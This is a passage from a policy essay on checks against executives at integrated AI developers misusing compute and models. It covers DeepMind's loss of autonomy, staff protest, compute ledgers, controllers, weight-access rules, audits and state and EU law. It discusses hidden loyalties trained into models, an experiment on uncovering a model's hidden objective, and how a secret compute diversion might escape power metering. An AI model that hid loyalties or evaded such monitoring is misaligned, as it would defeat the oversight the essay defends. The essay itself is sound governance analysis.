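Google removed that language in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead its development. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on national security. Hassabis, who had obtained DeepMind's original promise, was now publicly defending Google's decision to drop its version. He may have changed his mind or decided that he couldn't win, but either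 way the old promise had lost its most powerful defender.

In April 2026 Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using the company's products.

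*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, tried to prevent the agreement from inside. He first campaigned against Google's sales to US immigration agencies, emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, but got no reply. When the campaign grew to include the Pentagon deal, he wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign the deal.

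This is one campaigner's account, and Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. But his reasoning about leverage is convincing. He judged that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but that the threat of losing ten who were hard to replace might work. The most valuable potential ally was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think he used his influence to stop Google's own deal.

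Dean left in August to start a company. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues, which supports Turner's view that star researchers have bargaining power. But nothing public suggests that Dean left because of the Pentagon contract, and no senior figure is known to have threatened to leave over it. Resignations, including Turner's in June, also leave fewer critics inside the company.

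Some of DeepMind's London staff launched a union drive in May 2026, the first formal attempt at a frontier lab, according to Nolan. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's state conciliation service. A union with enough support can apply to force recognition, but the law then guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. A union might protect people who speak up, but it would have no legal right to reject a military contract or see how Google uses its chips.

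Open protest at Google seems to have weakened since 2018. About one employee in 20 signed the Maven letter, while about one in 300 signed the 2026 letter. The comparison is rough because the two campaigns differed. Some staff may support military work more than they did in 2018, and others may be more afraid of losing their jobs. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

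### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind. He became chairman of the lab and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president, and nobody took the title of chief executive. The next day, staff learned that some teams would move from DeepMind into the main company, two people told Reuters.

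Google had commercial reasons for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and Google's best models trailed those of several rivals, especially at coding. According to The Straits Times, splitting the lab between London and California had complicated decisions and frustrated researchers in both places. Google told Fortune that Hassabis had an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy, and that power was not moving to California.

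Three DeepMind engineers disagreed and told Nolan that power was moving to headquarters. One called it a small step in a trend already under way. Reuters described it as "a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy".

DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. Its models were late, its next ones needed Google's chips, and two of its most famous researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, had left for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in June. Pichai could reasonably argue that an expensive lab with disappointing results needed closer supervision.

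The change probably makes Pichai even better informed about what the lab is doing, but it makes the lab less able to resist him. Hassabis was a founder and Nobel laureate whose resignation as chief executive would have made headlines around the world. Kavukcuoglu is also a distinguished researcher, but as a senior vice president he has less independent authority to refuse an order.

Google then moved a team that looks for dangers in new models. In early September, about 90 people working on AI responsibility were due to leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees worried that being closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks.

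Such a move is defensible because reviewers shouldn't answer to the person whose product they are reviewing. Banks separate risk managers from traders for the same reason. But Alphabet's April filing lists Kent Walker as both president of global affairs and chief legal officer, so the team would be joining a part of the company whose job includes defending Google. The reviewers, who still ultimately answer to Pichai, may find it easier to criticise Kavukcuoglu's models but harder to write down something that would embarrass Google.

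### Policy disputes and power grabs

This history is limited evidence of whether employees would obey an illegal order. DeepMind's leaders lost arguments about money, product deadlines and military customers, which company management ordinarily decides. Selling AI to an elected government's defence department is legal, and many people think it is right. Employees who accepted the Pentagon contract might still refuse to help Pichai or Brin hack the Pentagon.

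An independent DeepMind might not have been safer either. It would have been a powerful lab under Hassabis and a small board, still using Google's chips. Its founders wanted outside oversight, but the ethics board did not last long, which suggests they could have struggled to make such oversight work.

A large listed company also has many people who might object. Alphabet has about 190,000 employees, and its Cloud, Search and advertising businesses have their own executives, who would lose a lot of money if the company were caught attempting a coup. Large investors can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares and ask difficult questions in public. A smaller lab with a charismatic leader and loyal staff, like OpenAI in 2023, could be more dangerous even if it rented all its chips.

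These are good reasons to doubt that an executive at Google or Meta could openly order the staff to help seize power. They offer less reassurance about the earlier stages, when an executive might only need to move a monitoring team, change who reports to whom or give more chips to a secret project. Those are normal management decisions. DeepMind's experience suggests that people below the top of Google can delay such decisions or complain about them but rarely reverse them. The 2014 promises also failed without anyone plotting against them, because nobody outside Google's management could enforce them once the company's interests had changed.

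Secrecy makes resistance even harder. Staff could organise against the Pentagon deal because newspapers reported it in advance. But few would hear about a project involving only a handful of executives and their AI systems, and a safety framework or whistleblower law can't help employees who don't know that anything is wrong.

Staff protest is a more useful check on projects that need hundreds of willing engineers than on projects that need only chips. It was strongest in 2018, when Google could not easily do the work without the employees who refused to do it. As AI takes over more of that work, a chief executive may stop worrying about a threat even from ten researchers who are irreplaceable today.

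## Which internal controls could do the work of an outside compute owner?

Staff can't protest a project they don't know about, so a company also needs controls on its chips and models. A separate compute owner secures its machines, keeps its own records, can check the lab's claims against them, and can cut off the lab's access. An integrated developer could give each of these jobs to people outside the lab, using methods familiar to accountants, banks and regulated utilities.

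| What a separate owner provides | Internal substitute | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A tamper-evident ledger of large compute jobs | A compute controller |
| Verification | Comparing the ledger with chip inventories and power meters | Internal auditors |
| Enforcement | The power to refuse or stop a job | The compute controller, who reports to independent directors |
| Security | Several people's approval for access to weights or to models without safeguards | Security staff and another department |

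### A large job from request to review

Suppose a researcher wants 20,000 H100e for two weeks. That is 6.7 million H100e-hours, worth about $9 million at the rental price used earlier. The researcher files a request that names the project, the model, the purpose and a senior person who takes responsibility. A *compute controller*, similar to a financial controller, checks that the request fits the budget and its stated purpose makes sense. The controller doesn't judge whether the research is worthwhile, and management still decides how to divide the chips between the lab, advertising and cloud customers. But nobody, including the chief executive, gets a large amount of compute without saying what it is for.

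Most jobs are too small to deserve this treatment. One possible threshold is a million H100e-hours per project, or about $1.3 million of compute, a sum for which many companies would want an extra signature on an ordinary purchase. At the end of 2025 DeepMind had roughly this much compute in 30 days:

1,583,000 H100e × 720 hours = 1.14 billion H100e-hours

At most 1,140 projects could therefore reach the threshold in a month, and probably far fewer would. A small team could keep up with that. The secret project imagined earlier, which took 5% of DeepMind's chips, would reach the threshold in under 13 hours. Unlike the legal thresholds for training runs, the rule would have to count inference too.

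Once the controller approves a job, the software that assigns work to chips writes an entry in the ledger, and another when the job ends. Each entry includes a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry would make the later ones inconsistent. This is only useful if somebody else holds copies of the codes, so the company could send the latest one every day to its independent directors and its outside auditor. They couldn't read the ledger from it, but they could later tell whether anyone had changed earlier entries. The same idea is well tested in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google's engineers designed and that helps browsers detect fraudulent website certificates.

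A ledger of this kind gives an employee who goes to a regulator a record that the chief executive can't quietly delete, though it doesn't guarantee that an entry was true when it was made.

Verification works like bookkeeping. Over any month, the following should balance:

installed chip-hours = large jobs + small jobs + idle and repair time

Internal auditors, who don't work for the lab, can get the number of chips from the company's asset register, which financial auditors already examine because the chips are worth many billions of dollars. If the two sides don't balance, the internal auditors ask the controller and the site operators why.

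Power meters give a separate check. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 1.09 kilowatts each. If Google's chips need about as much (its own designs may need less), the 5% diversion would draw:

79,150 × 1.09 kW = 86 MW

That is only about 2% of the power that all of Google's running AI chips would need, and metering errors could easily hide it. At a single 300-megawatt site, it would be 29% of the load. The auditors should therefore compare the ledger with the meters at each site, not just for the company as a whole.

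Balanced compute accounts would show that staff had declared all their compute use, but not that they had described it honestly. Auditors would also have to inspect the code and data of randomly chosen jobs, which a cloud company normally can't do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists secure compute, logging and weight protection among the risk areas that such auditors could examine. It also lists escalation and override controls, so the auditors could check whether anyone had ignored the controller.

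### Controls on the models

Compute records won't reveal a hidden loyalty that takes little compute to add, so the company also needs controls on who can access the weights and who can use versions of a model that lack safeguards. Forethought wants these controls to hold against even the most senior executives.

Under a several-person rule, someone who wants access states which model they need, why and for how long. Two people with different bosses must approve the request, and the permission later expires. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights, so such a rule is practical today. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* asks developers to go further and adopt "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Zero trust means that the system checks every request and gives nobody standing access because of rank.

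For models without safeguards, Forethought suggests requiring either permission from several people or an interface that logs and monitors all use. It also suggests not training such models at all, which would be simpler, but safety testers need them. To measure the worst its models could do, Meta, for example, may train versions that never refuse a request. A harder problem is that researchers adjust models all the time as part of their work, and any of these adjustments could produce a version that breaks the rules. Forethought admits that this problem needs more research.

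Separation of duties makes it harder for one person to corrupt a model during development. Different teams handle different stages, and at least two people review every piece of code. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of separate stages even after AI can do all the work, although this would slow development when speed looked most valuable. It also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and storing copies in several places, so that staff can regularly check that nobody has changed the model.

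A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody trained into the model from the start, so Forethought also recommends audits for hidden loyalties. It wants auditors to see the model's internals, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. An experiment suggests that this access matters a lot. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The objective had nothing to do with loyalty to a person, though, and a very capable AI workforce might hide a loyalty better than the experimenters hid the objective. If a company won't give outsiders full access, Forethought recommends that an internal team do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited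 one.

Logs of how executives use AI would help detect misuse that looks innocent in any one session. For example, planning a lobbying campaign is legal, and defenders routinely look for security holes. Forethought therefore recommends reviewing patterns of use over time, with information about each user's role. In an integrated firm, the people who read the chief executive's logs should work for the board's audit committee. The logs could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, as executives' emails already can.

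The AI itself could provide some of the resistance. Forethought wants models that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security, and to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would partly replace the human engineers who might once have refused.

Finally, many employees should have access to the strongest models. According to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, some companies give everyone internal access, while others limit it to selected teams or executives. Forethought would share research abilities with staff and auditors, so that nobody could build loyalties into a model that were too sophisticated for others to detect. It would share strategic abilities more widely still, but at first restrict hacking abilities to people who secure critical systems. Wide access conflicts with security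 only partly, because employees can use a model without being able to copy its weights. Employees should also be able to see how much compute each large project uses, which would make them much better at noticing unusual activity.

### A controller the chief executive can't dismiss

A controller needs the company's backing to refuse a job safely. If the controller refuses a request, the request's sponsor should be able to appeal to the independent directors, who answer in writing. The controller should also be able to pause a running job while asking questions. Leaving 100,000 H100e idle for a day wastes about $3.2 million of compute, so a second person should have to agree before any pause. That cost is only a weak reason to leave the decision to the lab.

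The collapse of the British bank HBOS is a warning about a control that depends on the chief executive's goodwill. Paul Moore ran the bank's regulatory risk department and told its directors in 2004 that its sales culture had outpaced its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him later that year. Moore's successor came from sales and had no experience of managing risk. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated Moore's complaints at the bank's request and sided with the bank.

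HBOS survived the 2008 crisis only through a takeover by Lloyds and a government rescue. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that the bank's risk department had lacked authority and expertise, and that the lending divisions had largely controlled their own risks. Keeping Moore might not have saved the bank, because he had worried mostly about how it sold products to the public, while the biggest losses, about £25 billion, came from lending to companies. But his dismissal showed his colleagues that they could lose their jobs if they kept raising concerns.

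HBOS had a risk department, a board and an outside auditor, so it formally had most of what a compute controller would need. The controller's independence has to cover employment as well as reporting lines. David Walker's 2009 review of British banks for the government recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove its chief risk officer. An AI developer should apply the same rule to its compute controller, and its independent directors should set the controller's pay, without a bonus that depends on the lab's progress.

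### Ring-fencing under one owner

One protected officer may still be isolated in a company the size of Alphabet. *Ring-fencing* gives a whole unit its own managers, rules and records under the same owner. Regulators have used it when a company owned a network that its competitors also needed, and two of their attempts are useful models for separating data centres from a lab.

BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, owned the lines into most homes and also sold phone and broadband services over them. Rivals complained that it favoured its own retail business. In 2005 BT gave the regulator, Ofcom, legally binding promises to avoid a competition inquiry that could have led to a break-up. BT put the local network into a new division called Openreach, which opened in January 2006. Openreach had to offer rivals the same products as BT's own retail arm, at the same prices and through the same computer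 systems. A board with a majority of independent members monitored whether it did so, but the head of Openreach still reported to BT's chief executive.

Competition grew quickly. Rivals were using their own equipment on about 200,000 of BT's lines at the start of 2006, and on more than five million three years later. Regulated prices had also fallen, so the growth wasn't all due to Openreach. The separation had less influence on big decisions. Ofcom concluded in 2016 that BT still had the ability and incentive to favour its own businesses when it planned and paid for the network.

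BT agreed to a stronger version in March 2017. Openreach became a legally separate company within the group, with more than 30,000 staff and a majority-independent board. That board now appoints the chief executive, though BT can veto its choice after notifying Ofcom, and BT still sets the overall budget. Also in March 2017, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had cut compensation payments to other telecoms companies for late installations in 2013 and 2014. The original ring-fence had failed to prevent these cuts, so the regulator had to punish them.

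The EU built stronger protections into its energy law in 2009. Many power companies owned both power stations and the high-voltage grid, and could use the grid to hold back competitors. Governments could make them sell the grid, but France, Germany and others wanted an alternative. Under the *independent transmission operator* model, the parent company keeps the grid in a subsidiary with its own staff, offices and computer systems. EDF, France's main power company, kept its grid operator, RTE, this way.

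Most of the operator's top managers must not have worked for the rest of the group in the previous three years, and they can't return to it for four years after leaving. A supervisory body, on which the parent has seats, appoints and dismisses them, but the national regulator can object if a dismissal looks unjustified. The parent can influence the operator's financial plans and borrowing through that body, but not its daily operations.

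Each operator also has a compliance officer who can enter its offices unannounced, see all the data needed for the job, attend important meetings and report to the regulator. The supervisory body can't dismiss this officer without the regulator's approval. A compute controller would need almost exactly this protection, which has been law in Europe for more than a decade.

The European Commission was broadly satisfied when it reviewed the model in 2014, though it had only a couple of years of experience to judge by. Governments have not always applied the rules in full. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had interpreted the rules on staff independence too narrowly. It is also hard to measure how much favouritism the model prevents, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without it.

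Google could use the same structure for its data centres. A subsidiary with its own board would run the chips and supply DeepMind, Search and Cloud under written terms. Pichai would set the annual budget and priorities, as BT's management does for Openreach, and the subsidiary would approve individual large jobs. Google could keep designing its chips and models together, although its engineers would need clear rules about what they may share between the subsidiary and the rest of Google. This would be much less disruptive than the forced sale considered earlier.

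But neither precedent was meant to stop a chief executive from misusing the network. Openreach has a duty to treat customers equally, which doesn't require it to ask what they are doing. BT's rivals also noticed poor treatment quickly and had good reason to complain to Ofcom, whereas nobody outside Google would lose anything obvious if DeepMind ran a secret project on spare chips. A ring-fenced compute unit would need an explicit duty to question large jobs, and someone outside the company who would listen to its concerns.

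### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI promise now

All three companies publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April, and was still the newest version in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April 2026. SpaceXAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which still carries the lab's old name, xAI, took effect on 30 June.

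| | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Partly. Safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development" | Yes. Meta will "regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use" | In general terms. Acceptable risk is a condition for "the use of the model" |
| Misuse by executives | Not specifically. Insider misuse is "effectively addressed by our baseline controls" | Not specifically. Weights need protection from "internal and external threat actors" | Not specifically. "Insider threats" are among the dangers that security must address |
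| Compute allocation | No | Only a promise of enough "computational resources" for safety work | No |
| Veto by someone outside management | None. "The appropriate governance function" decides | None. Release needs "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" | None. It refers to "internal governance structures and practices" |

Google's baseline controls against insiders are background checks and access restrictions. These make sense against a spy or a disgruntled engineer, but they do little against a chief executive, who has presumably passed the background check and can approve access. For models that cross its danger thresholds for weapons, hacking or manipulation, Google recommends further controls, including dedicated insider-risk teams and reviews of training data for tampering. It recommends measures "designed to prevent unilateral access", the closest thing in its framework to a several-person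 rule, only for models that have already made AI progress substantially faster. That could be late, since an insider might want to corrupt the model that speeds up progress.

Once a model reaches certain levels of ability, Google examines some internal uses before they begin, such as automating AI research or building security systems. These uses matter most for secret loyalties. But the framework doesn't name the people who decide whether the risk is acceptable, or require any of them to come from outside management. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls its new governance section "thin".

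Meta is clearer about who is responsible. Its Chief AI Officer oversees the process and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries it out. Either can approve a model's deployment after the safety review, but releases also need the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta's board oversees the company's general compliance but has no stated role in approving models. Meta also promises employees who report violations confidentiality and protection from retaliation. All such reports ultimately go to the internal governance team, the director and the Chief AI Officer, so an employee who suspected the Chief AI Officer would depend on the other recipients to act first.

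Of the three frameworks, Meta's has the best commitment to assess internal use. Meta will give the authorities summaries of these assessments "as appropriate", which lets it decide when to share them. The assessments cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, so they could miss an executive's deliberate misuse of an obedient model.

xAI offers the least detail. Its governance section consists of two sentences and names no decision-maker. It says that the full abilities of a model may be available only to "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies", which is sensible for keeping dangerous abilities from criminals but does nothing to ensure that SpaceXAI's own staff have access.

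The companies may have internal rules that they don't publish, and Google certainly has more security procedures than fit in 20 pages. The frameworks also focus on the dangers that regulators have asked about, mainly outsiders misusing models and models escaping control. Still, none of the frameworks contains a rule that an employee could cite when objecting to a suspicious use of compute.

### If the leader removes the controls

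The main objection to all these designs is that they are most needed to restrain the people who control the company, and those people can abolish them. Musk and Zuckerberg can each replace the directors who protect the controller, and Page and Brin can do so if they vote together. A new board could then dismiss the controller, reorganise the auditors and let one person approve access to the weights.

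Forethought concedes much of this, but replies that removing safeguards gets harder as they become established and people understand the reasons for them. A leader can justify scrapping a slow, annoying procedure by saying that it holds up research, but would find it much harder to give an innocent reason for scrapping an automatic ledger that delays hardly anyone. Forethought therefore wants research into safeguards that impose little burden, and wants companies to disclose theirs so that people would notice if one disappeared.

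The controls also help because a leader would have to remove them before gaining overwhelming power, while engineers, directors and governments could still respond. An opportunist might not bother to dismiss a controller and explain the dismissal to the board. Forethought adds that even powerful people have reason to support controls on everyone, because none of them can be sure of ending up on the winning side.

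Meta's revision of its framework is a small test of this argument. The first version, from February 2025, said that development of a model in the most dangerous category would stop. The 2026 version replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", though it also made it easier for a model to count as dangerous in the first place. Meta disclosed the replacement in a list of changes at the end of the document, but this doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Google's removal of its weapons pledge had similarly modest consequences, which suggests that visibility deters a leader only if somebody is ready to act on what they see.

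Neither change had anything to do with a power grab, which points to a weakness in Forethought's reply. Companies can weaken their controls one at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, under leaders with no bad intentions. An opportunist who arrives or grows more ambitious later may find most of the controls already weakened. One remedy is to slow such changes. A company could promise that nobody may suspend the ledger or the several-person rule without 90 days' notice to the independent directors and an outside body, with a short exception for genuine emergencies.

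The ledger would probably survive best if outsiders receive the daily hash. A chief executive could order staff to stop keeping it, but the outsiders would notice within a day, and nobody could rewrite earlier entries undetected. Reconciliation would also be fairly durable if an outside accounting firm took part. A company listed in the US must announce a change of auditor within four business days, although financial auditors currently have no duty to check what the chips were doing.

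The controller's power to stop jobs depends much more on who owns the company. At Alphabet, independent directors would give the controller some protection against Pichai, but not against Page and Brin together. At Meta and SpaceX, they would give little protection unless a regulator also had to approve the controller's dismissal, as with compliance officers in the European energy sector. A legally binding promise to a regulator, like BT's in 2005, would have much the same effect.

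Requiring approval from several people and separating duties should work well against the head of a lab or a rogue senior engineer. These controls work against a chief executive only while the other approvers are willing to refuse and hard to replace. Audits for secret loyalties have the same weakness when employees carry them out, and a determined leader could make them useless by limiting what the auditors see. Models that refuse to help with a coup are a safeguard only until someone retrains them, so they depend on the controls over training.

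Wide staff access to models is the easiest safeguard to lose, because labs have legitimate reasons to restrict dangerous models and can do so without announcing it. The company could at least track how many people can use each model and tell its directors whenever that number falls sharply.

Google, Meta and SpaceX could start the ledger without waiting for a law. They already collect nearly all the data for it, and a daily code sent to a few outsiders would reveal no trade secrets.

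## Which outsiders can still see into an integrated developer, and stop it?

An integrated developer has no separate compute owner, but it still deals with regulators, suppliers, customers and investors. The company could send any of them the daily code from a compute ledger, though this helps only if somebody asks questions when the code stops arriving. The table gives a rough judgement of what outsiders could do today about an executive's secret project at Google, Meta or SpaceX.

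| Outsider | What it can see | What it can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state regulators | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing directly, but they can seek fines | Months or years |
| European Commission | Documents and, on demand, the models | Sales in the EU | Probably months |
| Outside auditors and evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Nothing | Days to a year |
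| Chip designers and manufacturers | Orders and deliveries | New chips | Months |
| Electricity suppliers | How much power a site takes from the grid | A site's grid supply, in principle | Minutes, if they had a legal reason |
| Customers and investors | Service, prices and accounts | Some revenue and new money | Months |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs show them | Nothing alone | Days or weeks, if somebody acts |
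| Police and courts | Whatever a warrant covers | Almost anything | About a day, with good evidence |

The last row matters most. If prosecutors could show that an executive was using a data centre to hack the army, a judge could probably approve a search or an emergency order within a day. But prosecutors lack early evidence, and most of the other outsiders who might supply it depend on the company's own account of what it is doing.

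### Treating the lab as a customer

Heim and colleagues start from the principle that a firm should treat its own lab like any other customer of its data centres. Google's staff would therefore have to report DeepMind's large training runs.

But the same management controls both the provider's report and the lab's, so Heim and colleagues also want more outside scrutiny of such firms. They recommend spot checks on compute providers and suggest a *chip registry*, in which companies would have to report sales and transfers of the most advanced AI chips. A regulator could then compare the chips Google received with those in Google's records. For TPUs, the figures would have to come from Google's manufacturing partners.

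Heim and colleagues think *prudential regulations* may be necessary in the longer term. The term comes from banking, where such rules govern how banks operate so that they stay sound. For compute, the rules would require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers. In an integrated firm, that would mean something like the ring-fencing described earlier. A firm that broke the rules could lose its operating licence or its access to the newest chips.

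A licence is the strongest of these remedies, because a regulator could suspend it without first proving a crime. But suspending a licence that covered all of Google's data centres would also cut off the many businesses that run on Google Cloud. No regulator would do that over a suspicion, and Google's management would know it. A threat to suspend a separate licence, covering only the large jobs a company runs for its own lab, would be much more believable.

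### The federal rules that lapsed

These proposals built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that had fast enough connections between its machines and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. Developers had to report their largest training runs, how they protected the weights and how their models did in safety tests. Cloud companies were to check the identity of foreign customers and report any large training runs those customers did.

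Even in full force, the order would have revealed little about an executive's secret project. Officials would have known where Google's clusters were, but not what ran on them. Cloud companies did not have to report American customers, and Heim and colleagues point out that the order specified no method for checking developers' reports about themselves.

The Commerce Department had proposed two rules, one requiring quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners and the other covering foreign cloud customers, but had finalised neither when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That left the states to write most of the American rules.

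### What the new laws cover

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is already in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows the same model and adds an audit requirement. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules also start in January 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to publish a safety framework start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

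All three laws put their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and works differently.

| Law | Models used only inside the firm | Records of compute | Abuse by executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered, with summaries of risk assessments every three months | Not required | Not named |
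| New York | Covered in the same way | Not required, but a state office can add reporting rules | Not named |
| Illinois | Covered in the same way, with an annual audit from 2028 | Not required | Not named |
| EU | Mostly not covered | The total used to train each model | Not named |

The laws cover internal use better than one might expect. A developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

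But the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what an executive might do. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An executive who personally directed a hacking campaign would provide that oversight, so the campaign might fall outside the definition. A coup that hurt few people might not count either.

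The timing of reports is another weakness. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a warning within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These deadlines start only once the company knows about an incident, and most kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. The 30-day diversion of DeepMind's chips would trigger none of these deadlines, and it could begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

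None of the three laws lets a state halt a training run or switch off a model. New York comes closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer can't legally build or run a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. But the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. In the statement, a publicly traded company has to name only owners who hold at least 50%. If that means 50% of the stock, Meta wouldn't have to name Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes but only 13.5% of the stock.

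The fines are small too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about 1.3% of the $76 million it would cost to rent the diverted chips for a month. New York and Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The laws could still be useful, because a developer that breaks its own framework is breaking the law. If Google's framework included a compute ledger and a rule that several people must approve access to weights, an attorney general could sue if Google ignored them. Frameworks must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties". A chief executive can probably authorise such a change alone today, but doing so would be unauthorised if the framework required several people to approve it. The company could drop the rule, but it would have to publish the new framework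 and a justification within 30 days.

### The auditor in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use third parties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030.

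Under the Illinois bill, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever material is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

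The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention compute, the auditor has no obvious reason to count chips. But the auditor's report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. An auditor who took this seriously would ask whether the company has a compute controller and, if so, whether the chief executive could dismiss that person.

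An annual audit is too slow to interrupt a month-long project. It might still deter one if the auditor examined a tamper-evident ledger covering the whole year, since the executive would have to hide the project for that long.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers over a narrower set of models. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵-operation threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. They must document the compute used to train each model and hand over that record on request. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can restrict its sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Under the act's timetable, it has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would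 be more than $12 billion.

These duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market. They mostly don't cover a model that never leaves the company, though they may cover a modified version of one already on the market. Withdrawing a model from the market also wouldn't stop an executive from running it privately in Texas.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. A company could include misuse by its own leaders among these, but the code doesn't require it to. Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

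### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, are not on that list.

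The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Its promises are voluntary, though the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of them as "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

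The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to those that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

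Google, Meta and SpaceX could therefore all have an outside safety auditor within weeks, a year before Illinois requires one. But the deadline is only for hiring the auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the work. A company could ask its auditor to reconcile its compute records, or only to check that its safety policy exists. The board committee has a more basic problem at SpaceX, because Musk can replace any director on it.

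### Evaluators inside the lab

An auditor who visits once a year sees much less than one who works in the building. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

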